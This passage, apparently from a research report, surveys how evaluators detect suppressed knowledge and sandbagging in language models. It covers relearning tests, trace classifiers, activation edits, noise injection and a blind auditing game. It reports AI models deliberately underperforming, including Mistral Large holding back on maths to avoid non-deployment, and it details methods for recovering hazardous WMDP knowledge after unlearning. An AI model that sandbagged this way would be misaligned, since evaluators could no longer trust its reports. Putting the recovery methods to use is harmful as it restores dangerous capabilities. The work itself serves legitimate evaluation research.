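An evaluator may not know what was in the forget set, but fine-tuning on public text about a related subject can be enough to bring the knowledge back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and call it benign relearning. They picked 15 WMDP questions that a model could no longer answer, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write general paragraphs from the articles. The paragraphs didn't contain the answers to any test question. After fine-tuning on them, a model unlearned by gradient ascent improved from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4.

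The judge scored written answers for quality, so some of this gain could come from the model regaining fluent English. Gradient ascent tends to destroy fluency, and training on almost any ordinary text might help restore it. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by improved fluency. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn the Harry Potter books, then fine-tuned it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and the model could name her again. This kind of recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and became harder as the unlearning went deeper.

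To study why this happens, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark", made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model went back to writing "Mark" in all of the tests if the pair had appeared seven times, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Relearning apparently depends on strong links between what the evaluator teaches and what the model has to recall. Random birthdays have few such links, which may be another reason why they didn't return.

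In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of fine-tuning data. They put Yi-6B, an open model, through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code, which cut its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to zero. The table shows how much accuracy returned for each type and amount of fine-tuning data, with amounts given as a share of the forget set.

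| Fine-tuning data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set itself | 67.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| The retain set | 0.1 | 11.2 | 45.2 | 75.9 |
| Unrelated text | 0.0 | 6.5 | 38.8 | 65.7 |

An evaluator who stopped at 10% with unrelated text would have found nothing. Prompting didn't recover the knowledge either. Xu and colleagues tried paraphrases, a jailbreak and worked examples on the same model, and accuracy never rose above 0.03%.

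The first row is the least informative, because the model may have learned the material again. The other rows don't have that problem, but this much gradient ascent had ruined the model. Even in a slightly milder run, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any school maths problems. Part of what returned was therefore probably a general ability to handle text.

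Xu and colleagues classify unlearning by whether it damages the rest of the model and whether fine-tuning can reverse it. An honest provider would want permanent removal with no other damage, which Xu and colleagues never achieved in their main experiments. They came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. They call the loss "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because they didn't fine-tune this model on any of the forgotten material. The model had also lost 14 points of accuracy on the retain set.

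*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a cause of these recoveries. Fine-tuning on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material may restore the knowledge better than fine-tuning on text about the same subject. An evaluator should therefore fine-tune on questions in several formats, even if their content is only loosely related to the missing knowledge.

### A comparison with real retraining

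Retraining from scratch is practical with small image classifiers. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained networks to sort small pictures into ten classes and then made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without those pictures.

After unlearning, the networks classified about 50% of the forgotten pictures correctly, much like the network that had never seen them. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set alone. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. The network that had never seen the pictures stayed at about 50%, so the retain set can't have taught the others to classify them, and the information must have survived the unlearning.

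The effect appeared only with unusual pictures. A network will usually classify a picture of an ordinary aeroplane correctly even if it has never seen that picture, so there is nothing to recover. For the same reason, an evaluator should test a language model on obscure facts that a well-informed model couldn't guess.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that recovery was weaker when they replaced the retain set with pictures the networks hadn't trained on. Outside evaluators rarely have a provider's training data, so they may recover less than the provider could. Image classifiers are very different from chatbots, but this experiment has the clean comparison that most work on language models lacks.

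### Could the test be teaching the answers?

The main objection to relearning tests is that fine-tuning might teach the model the facts it seems to recall. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with questions about the invented authors in TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. They chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, so it couldn't have known the answers. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 questions, and its score on the remaining questions improved significantly.

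The model had presumably learned patterns in the questions, such as the kind of answer that tends to be right. If the model had undergone unlearning, an evaluator might have taken the improvement as proof of hidden knowledge.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It takes networks that have unlearned one of the ten handwritten digits and refits their last layer on all ten. These networks then recognise the missing digit between 94.9% and 98.5% of the time, but a network trained from scratch without that digit reaches 95.3% after the same refitting. Refitting can teach the digit to a network that had never seen it, so a high score afterwards is very weak evidence that an unlearned network kept the knowledge.

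The objection doesn't explain every result. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had cut a model's score on WMDP biology to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples on other topics can't contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

Fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question without restoring everything it could once do with the knowledge. Feng and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways. Fine-tuning tended to bring unlearned models back to their original accuracy when the score was based on the letter the model rated most likely. Recovery was much weaker, particularly after NPO, when the score was based on the full answer text the model rated most likely. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found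 that fine-tuning after RMU restored multiple-choice answers but not the ability to complete sentences. An evaluator should report both kinds of result, because someone planning an attack needs to do more with the knowledge than answer multiple-choice questions.

### Subtracting what a control would learn

The best answer to the objection is a control model that never had the knowledge. The evaluator gives it the same fine-tuning as the suspect model and subtracts whatever it gains. If $s$ is the suspect's score on the held-out facts, $c$ the control's and $o$ the original model's, the share of the knowledge that has returned is

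$$R = \frac{s - c}{o - c}.$$

Suppose the original scores 70%, the suspect scores 62% after fine-tuning, and the control scores 34% after the same fine-tuning. Then

$$R = \frac{62 - 34}{70 - 34} = \frac{28}{36} \approx 78\%.$$

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which doesn't include a control, would be 62/70, or 89%. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a rate of 34/70, or 49%, which could easily be mistaken for recovering half of it.

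With 200 held-out questions, the 28-point gap between the suspect and the control is almost six times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The 78% estimate is much less precise. Its 95% range runs from about 54% to just over 100% if the errors in the three scores are independent. An evaluator could confidently report that knowledge had returned, but not exactly how much.

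The difficult part is finding a suitable control. An older model may predate the facts, as Phi-1.5 predated TOFU, but it may also be worse at learning from examples. The evaluator could instead use an open model of similar ability with an equally low score, provided that its developer didn't use unlearning too. The evaluator can also mix questions about invented facts into the held-out set. No model can have learned those answers, so if the suspect model does better than guessing on them, it has learned patterns in the questions. Ideally the evaluator would use several controls, since each can go wrong in a different way.

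The provider may also refuse to share the original model. Without it, the evaluator can still compare the suspect model with the control to show that some knowledge returned, but can't calculate what share of the lost knowledge that was.

### What real absence looks like

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge should do about as well on it as on comparable material it has never seen. In an image-classifier example from *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), the original network recognised 99.96% of a group of its training pictures. A network retrained without them recognised 58.5%, close to its 59.5% on test pictures that neither network had trained on. An unlearned model that scored 5% on the removed training pictures would have forgotten too much, and the low score would be a sign of unlearning.

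Evaluators can be most confident that a language model lacks knowledge of a subject when its developer filtered that subject out of the training data from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If the facts never entered the weights, fine-tuning on some of them can't bring back the rest. The model would learn the facts the evaluator taught it, but it would have to learn each independent fact separately, so its score on held-out facts would stay close to the control's.

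A provider might get a similar result by distilling the unlearned model into a new network that starts from random weights. Facts that the unlearned model still stored but never expressed would probably not reach the new network. This could be a legitimate way to remove knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed, though it would take far more compute than ordinary unlearning. Some knowledge might still get through, because the probabilities a model assigns to different words can reveal more than the words it outputs.

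A filtered or distilled model should pass a relearning test because the knowledge really is missing.

### Why a negative result is weaker evidence

If held-out facts return and the control stays low, the weights must have contained those facts. If nothing returns, the knowledge may be gone, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong data, learning rate or number of steps. Too much training can also hinder recovery, which became less successful after 40 steps in one of Hu and colleagues' experiments.

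Some methods are designed to resist fine-tuning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures unlearning by how slowly a model relearns the forgotten data, and introduces a method that makes recovery harder. A model that relearns slowly may have lost the knowledge, or it may just be harder to train. Deeb and Roger faced this problem with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They had to try many learning rates and training lengths before fine-tuning the RepNoise model gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model.

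Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because restoring some facts would not restore the others. They found no existing method that defeated the test this way.

A negative result can be much weaker evidence than a positive one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a relearning test detects suppressed knowledge 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and that suppression and removal seem equally likely beforehand. After a positive result, the probability of suppression is about 94%. After a negative result, it is still about 17%. If the test detected suppression only half the time, the probability after a negative result would be 34%.

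Evaluators can make a negative result more convincing by running the same procedure on a model that they know has hidden knowledge. If the procedure recovers that knowledge but recovers none from the model being tested, poor technique is a less likely explanation for the negative result.

### Demonstrations that restore a skill

Password-locked models are useful for this check and extend it to skills. Deeb and Roger's method needs independent facts, and they point out that a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts, since practice on one program helps with the next. An evaluator can instead measure how much training it takes to restore the skill. A few demonstrations can't teach a model to program from scratch, so a large improvement after so few suggests that the model could already program.

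*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the locked ability without the password. This worked even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain, so an evaluator might be able to test for a dangerous skill using harmless examples. The UK AI Security Institute used one demonstration in part of its blind trial.

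The demonstrations have to be good, and an evaluator testing a model on expert work may not have an expert to write them. The paper also tested reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. An evaluator who couldn't write a working exploit might still be able to check whether one worked. Reinforcement learning often recovered the locked performance, but less reliably than demonstrations did. One likely reason is that a model gets no reward to learn from if it never succeeds.

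Elicitation is probably harder after unlearning than these results suggest, because unlearning may damage the ability itself. Unlocking a password-locked model with demonstrations is only an easy test of an evaluator's procedure. A procedure that fails it is too weak to provide much evidence about any other model.

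## Looking for traces of unlearning in outputs and activations

An evaluator can use a relearning test to look for the missing knowledge, and can also look for traces that the unlearning left on the model. Some of these traces appear when the model answers questions unrelated to the forgotten subject, so the evaluator may be able to find them without knowing what the provider removed.

### Traces on unrelated questions

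Unlearning can affect unrelated answers because a model uses many of the same weights for everything. RMU, for example, penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text but doesn't prevent them completely. The remaining shift may be too small to make any answer wrong or clumsy, but if it is similar across answers, a classifier can learn to recognise it.

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, put the same questions to a model and to an unlearned copy of it, then trained small neural networks to tell which of the two had produced each answer. Some networks received only the text of the answer, while others received the pre-logit activations, the last vectors a model computes before it scores each possible next token. They report accuracy above 90% even on questions unrelated to the unlearned material, and find that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models.

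That figure doesn't hold for every combination of model, method and input. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, describes tests on four open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous subjects through RMU or NPO. NPO damages a model's answers in general, and the classifier recognised Zephyr-7B's answers after NPO from the text alone with 99–100% accuracy. RMU is harder to detect. On MMLU questions, Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a table of results from the study, gives a text-only accuracy of 95.8% for Yi-34B, 78.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 76.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 53.7% for Zephyr-7B. Guessing would give 50%. Detection was easiest for the largest model and hardest for the smallest, but four models is a small sample, and the two in the middle don't follow the trend.

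The questions used to train the classifier matter too. The table shows text-only accuracy after RMU, as percentages.

| Model | Classifier's training questions | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95.5 | 51.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Yi-34B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

A classifier trained only on hazardous questions learns to recognize answers damaged by unlearning, so it doesn't help when the answers are undamaged. UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, is the hardest test because none of it was in the classifier's training data.

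Activations give a much clearer signal. Wizwand's *RMU unlearning detection* lists a best accuracy of more than 99% for each of the four models. In one example from the summary, Yi-34B had to pick out the spatial clustering algorithms from several methods. The original and the RMU version both answered correctly with a sensible explanation, and a reader couldn't have told them apart. The researchers ran 3,000 MMLU questions through both versions and measured each activation's position along the direction in which the activations varied most. The two versions had visibly different distributions in layers 13 to 15.

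### Using the classifier on a provider's model

Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers on answers from both the original model and its unlearned copy, but a provider may not give an outside evaluator the original. The evaluator could instead train a classifier on open models and hope that it works on the provider's. On their conference poster, Chen and colleagues say that detection from activations generalises strongly across models. According to Papernotes, however, classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi transferred reasonably well, while those trained on Llama transferred poorly. The experiments also cover only two unlearning methods, and a provider might use another.

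Combining many answers would help less than it seems to. If a classifier judges 67.6% of individual answers correctly, as with Llama on UltraChat, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but only if the classifier's errors were independent. If an ordinary model happens to write like the unlearned models in the training data, the classifier will misjudge most of its answers, and collecting more won't correct the mistake. The lie detector that had learned to recognise particular models failed for a similar reason.

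A classifier trained only on original and unlearned models also may not distinguish unlearning from other kinds of training. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that activation probes meant to detect sandbagging also flagged almost all examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a trace classifier flags models that have had ordinary fine-tuning, such as training on customer-service conversations.

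Unlearning can also leave a simpler trace by weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examines six versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned WMDP biology by different methods. The original model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, while a version trained to claim ignorance of the forgotten subject, using a method called IDK-AP, refused none. An evaluator could notice this from the answers alone, although other fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

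### Reading the forget set from activations

An evaluator with white-box access can check whether the model still represents the forgotten material distinctively. The original WMDP study trained linear probes to predict the correct answer to each question from the activations. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) used probes for an easier task, classifying whether a text belonged to the forget set. Even a successful probe of this second type doesn't recover the forgotten facts.

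Their method compares the model before and after unlearning. Let $Y$ record whether a text was in the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations that the text produces before and after. The information that each set of activations carries about $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{only before}} + I_{\text{shared}}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{only after}} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge. They estimate it by training a probe on each model's activations and penalising the probes when their predictions disagree. If half the texts are from the forget set, residual knowledge is at most one bit.

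The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and then unlearned some of them. Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model retrained without the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
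| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| simNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The last row is a useful control. If texts in the forget set had stood out because of their style, the probes would have detected them in the retrained model too.

A low figure, such as RMU's, doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Goel and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound, and relearning experiments have repeatedly recovered knowledge after RMU, including the birth years of invented people. RMU may have left the facts in a form that these probes can't detect. A high figure is also ambiguous, because a probe might identify a text by the damage that unlearning did to its representation rather than by the model's memory of the content.

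The measure does predict recovery to some extent. Its correlation with the success of fine-tuning attacks was between 0.60 and 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. An evaluator could also use the probes to choose which questions to pursue. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two probes give for a text being in the forget set, Goel and colleagues calculate

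$$\text{risk} = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\bigl(1-|p_1-p_2|\bigr).$$

For a question about the writing style of Xin Lee Williams, an invented author, the probabilities were 0.92 before unlearning and 0.85 after, which gives a risk of 0.82. For a question about a book by another invented author, the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.17, which gives a risk of 0.12. The evaluator would do better to start with the question about Williams.

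These methods all require the model from before unlearning. An evaluator who has it can compare the two models' scores to see what changed, so the probes are mainly useful for judging how thorough the unlearning was.

Other researchers have tried to work out which data a model unlearned. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out that someone might infer what a model has forgotten even if no question brings it back. At best, with white-box access, they could identify examples from the forget set with 99% accuracy. Another attempt to sort texts into forgotten, retained and never seen, using models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, did little better than guessing. A reliable method could help an evaluator tell whether the forget set covered a whole subject or only the questions on a test.

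### Reversing a shift in the activations

Some unlearning methods push the model's activations in a consistent direction when it reads about the forgotten subject. An evaluator who can find that direction can remove it while the model is running, without any training, and see whether the answers return. If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length one, the edited activation is

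$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai did this to an RMU version of Zephyr-7B and recovered some of its knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* extends the test to other methods. It takes $\mathbf{v}$ from the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on text about the forgotten subject. The original Llama 3 8B scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

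| Unlearning method | Share of the loss recovered | Score after unlearning | Score with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 61% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9% | 42.1% |

Removing random directions recovered nothing significant, and MMLU scores stayed flat, so the edits didn't simply make the models better at multiple-choice tests. But the NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the question, so its 64% is hard to interpret.

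Even for RMU, the scores may overstate how much knowledge the edit recovered. In a small sample of answers that changed after the edit, the model's reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. The unlearned models themselves were part of the problem, because the figures were only 63% and 60% for answers that had been right all along.

Editing activations can also understate how much capability remains. Fine-tuning the same RMU model on school maths problems raised its biology score to 69.5%, recovering about 92% of the loss. An evaluator who only edited activations would have missed much of that. In the ILU-RMU model, at least, unlearning wasn't a disguised form of refusal. Removing the direction that controls refusals cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero but had no effect on the biology score.

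Results with LUNAR, a more recent unlearning method, show that an evaluator may not need the original model. LUNAR retrains one matrix in one layer so that questions about the forgotten subject produce activations that lead to "I don't know". A researcher tested a Llama 2 7B model that had unlearned a set of invented legal contracts this way. The model answered about 5% of questions on the contracts correctly, but with 16 attempts at each question, it answered about 30% correctly at least once.

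The researcher compared the model's average activations on questions it declined and questions it answered, layer by layer. The difference stood out clearly at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed. Partly removing the difference there raised accuracy to 45%, and the text remained coherent. When the researcher also had the original weights, they could isolate the change exactly, and accuracy rose to 100%.

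LUNAR is easy to reverse this way because it makes one concentrated change, and because the model says it doesn't know the answer, which shows the evaluator which questions to compare. A method that spread its changes over many layers, or left the model giving ordinary wrong answers, would be harder to reverse. The contracts were also synthetic, and knowledge from a model's original training may not be as easy to recover.

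### Adding noise to the weights

Several other white-box methods come from research on models that underperform on purpose. Developers tested these methods on models that had been instructed, incentivized or trained to give bad answers, but not on unlearned models.

Noise injection is the simplest. Random changes to a model's weights normally make it worse, but if the model is holding back, they may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before they destroy the ability underneath. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise from a normal distribution to the weights and increased its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They did this with five sets of random numbers and calculated an improvement ratio:

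$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

The evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't have to see their values, so a provider could run the test on its own servers.

| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
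| Phi-3 medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | School maths | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A classifier given only these ratios identified underperformance in models it hadn't been trained on with 96.2% accuracy. The Mistral Large result is the most realistic, because nobody told the model to fail. It read a developer's note implying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at maths, and it solved about 20 of 30 problems. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

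Large ratios can be misleading. A model that deliberately chooses wrong answers might score 5% on a four-option test. If noise makes it guess at random, its score rises to 25% and the ratio is 5, even though it has recovered no knowledge. The evaluator should check that the best score is well above chance and confirm it on new questions, since Tice and colleagues picked theirs from hundreds of attempts.

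A later comparison found much less consistent results. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tuned the noise on one set of questions and measured its effect on others. The noise raised the MMLU score of Qwen3-32B, which was instructed to underperform, from 27% to 56%, but did not improve GPT-OSS-20B's score. Two password-locked Mistral models scored only about 15% with noise, compared with more than 50% when the prompt included five solved examples. On models with a stronger lock called circuit breaking, noise left scores at about zero.

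There is only indirect evidence that adding noise to an unlearned model's weights can reveal suppressed knowledge. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, which also changes them slightly, can bring back supposedly forgotten material. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (2025) proposes a technique that disturbs a model's intermediate activations, as part of an audit of six unlearning algorithms. Noise might work for similar reasons, but an evaluator shouldn't read much into a failure, because random changes to the weights won't restore knowledge that is gone.

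### Interventions on the parts that withhold an ability

More precise interventions try to find what makes the model hold back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered science questions honestly in one condition and badly in another. At each layer, they took the direction $\mathbf{v}$ from the average underperforming activation to the average honest one. During an underperforming run, they then changed the activation's position along that direction to its average honest value, $t$:

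$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (t - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Changing this one number at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96% of the gap between the two conditions.

The edit works only at certain layers. Tan and colleagues propose that early layers encode the intention to fail along this direction, and a later layer uses it to compute the answer. If the evaluator edits too early, later layers write the intention back, and if the evaluator edits too late, the model has already computed the wrong answer. In one run with Llama 3 8B, editing any layer from 11 to 19 worked.

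The method failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, with a median recovery between 1% and 5%. Circuit breaking trains a model to move its internal representations away from their original values, much as RMU does, so this failure may be more relevant to unlearning than the successes. However, removing one direction did recover knowledge after RMU, possibly because RMU changes only a few layers, while circuit breaking altered the representations across a band of layers covering about half the model.

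Tan and colleagues fully unlocked the circuit-broken models by recording a model's activations as it read the password and inserting them into a run without the password. This is nearly the same as entering the password, so the full recovery is unsurprising. A wrong password in the same format worked just as well, which might help an evaluator who suspects a lock and can guess the password's format.

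Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a wider pattern among attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They recorded each head's activity on 400 MMLU questions, linked the quarter of head pairs whose activity was most closely related, and sorted the heads into groups. When a model was told to underperform, heads had fewer links within their own groups in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. The drops were small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

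They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. In a stronger version, they used a few correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to those heads, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score from 16.5% to 76.8%. On one of the password-locked models, the trained version reached only 52.3%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 57.8% without access to the model's internals, so an evaluator should try that simpler method first.

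Both teams compared the same weights in an honest condition and an underperforming one. An unlearned model may fail in every condition, leaving no honest run for comparison. An evaluator could use the original model instead, as in the RMU experiments, but would need the provider to supply it. Deception probes, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's blind trial, would have nothing to detect in a model that had lost the knowledge.

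### From a trace to an intention

Like the cross-context consistency test, a trace detector would raise many false alarms if few models had undergone unlearning. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on both unlearned and ordinary models, and 5% of models are unlearned. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{unlearned}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90\times0.05}{0.90\times0.05+0.10\times0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 32\%.$$

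Out of 1,000 models, the detector would flag 45 of the 50 unlearned ones and 95 of the 950 others. Even with 99% accuracy, about one alarm in six would be false.

An evaluator can improve these odds by testing only models that already look suspicious, such as one with an unexplained drop in virology scores. If 30% of those models had undergone unlearning, 79% of the alarms from the detector with 90% accuracy would be correct. This assumes that the drop itself doesn't make the detector more likely to flag a model that hasn't undergone unlearning.

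A correct alarm shows that a model has undergone unlearning, but it doesn't show why. Suppose developers had used unlearning to mislead an evaluator in one in ten of the unlearned models, and for privacy, safety or copyright reasons in the rest. Only four or five of the detector's 140 alarms, about 3%, would then involve deception. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody can estimate the real one because there is no documented case of such deception.

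The content of the forget set would be better evidence of the provider's motive. If a model had forgotten the published questions of a dangerous-capability test but could still answer new ones on the same subject, privacy or safety would be a poor explanation. The provider might still have removed the questions to make the test fairer, by stopping the model from reciting memorised answers. The provider's training records could show whether that was the reason.

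## How detection methods did in a blind trial

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding something, which an evaluator would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial closer to an evaluator's position, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests.

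The blue team received the models' weights and their test transcripts. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 when it could also fine-tune the models. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four. It also wasn't allowed to work out which original model each one came from.

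The tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Intercode CTF (hacking exercises in which the model searches for a hidden string) and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless model, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough.

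| Model | What it did | Probability without training access | Probability with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on most of the tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability only on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless and weak, but looked like a large model | 95% | 95% |

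The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. If it had called every model harmless, it would have got three right. Its first report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed".

Even the correct verdicts were shaky. In the first phase, the blue team correctly put a 75% probability on Oak hiding ability on the hacking test, but it put 92% on Oak hiding reasoning ability on BIG-Bench Hard, where Oak hid nothing. In the second phase, it gave both Maple and Oak 49%, just under the cut-off, which counted as right for Maple and wrong for Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to fit the rules for winning.

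### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts had been useful in an easier practice game, where the blue team classified four of five models correctly. One sandbagging model had rounded results to one decimal place when the task required two, and had dropped the last row of a table for no reason. An honest model would be unlikely to do either.

Cedar made no such mistakes, and its errors looked like those of a weaker model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, a couch and four chairs, it answered 8 instead of 11, and the small reference model answered 6. In the blue team's tests on models told to sandbag, its automated scanners had flagged 84% of the transcripts. Neither the scanners nor the people reading by hand found anything suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

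The same tools also raised false alarms about harmless models. An AI agent that read Baobab's science answers noted its 49.9% score and suggested that Baobab was aiming for a middling result, but Baobab scored higher on that test than the model the red team had started from. In the practice game, the model with the most flagged passages was an unaltered open model.

Oak's transcripts were more informative. It kept repeating commands that had already failed, often because it wrote them in a format the test software couldn't read. The reference model made some similar mistakes, so the blue team couldn't rule out that Oak simply lacked the ability. The red team noted that software that accepted more formats might have removed the gap between Oak's hidden and visible performance. An evaluator can easily check for this by correcting the format of failed commands and running them again.

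### A small model that looked large

Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that passed their input on unchanged. The extra layers raised its parameter count to 73 billion and made it about three times slower than a 70-billion-parameter model, but had no effect on its answers. Yew scored 18% on the hacking test and 26% on the science test, close to the reference model's 21% and 30%.

The blue team concluded that the model was sandbagging because it seemed to be a large model but performed like a small one. The team had the same small model for comparison, but the resemblance wasn't conclusive, because a sandbagging model might imitate a weaker one. According to Taylor and colleagues, the team made this error because it assumed the models it received would be more capable than the reference model, and became suspicious when one wasn't.

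An evaluator could make the same mistake with any model that scores low for its size, perhaps because its developers trained it on too little data or on poor data. Yew is also an extreme case of the problem with estimating size from rare facts. Its knowledge of them would suggest about 8 billion parameters, but it had 73 billion and had forgotten nothing.

### Prompting

The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It added 16 different instructions to the tests, including encouragement, a prayer, psalms and orders to fail. The team reasoned that a psalm shouldn't help an honest model with chemistry, so a model that scored higher with one might have been hiding some of its ability.

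The harmless models improved too, sometimes after unrelated text. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model. Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking test led to the team's one correct suspicion, but the team had no principled way to separate that gain from the others. It also had too many combinations of prompt, model and test to repeat each one often enough to rule out chance. Taylor and colleagues analysed the results after the game and found no significant difference in average gain between tests where a model was hiding ability and tests where it wasn't.

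The largest gain from prompting was a false alarm. Maple won or drew 5% of its tic-tac-toe games at first, and 48% after the blue team showed it an example of a successful game. The opponent always made the same moves in reply, so Maple could succeed by copying the example.

Prompting became informative when Taylor and colleagues compared each altered model with its original. The sandbagging models generally gained more from prompts than their originals did. The blue team couldn't make this comparison, and outside evaluators usually can't either.

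### Deception probes

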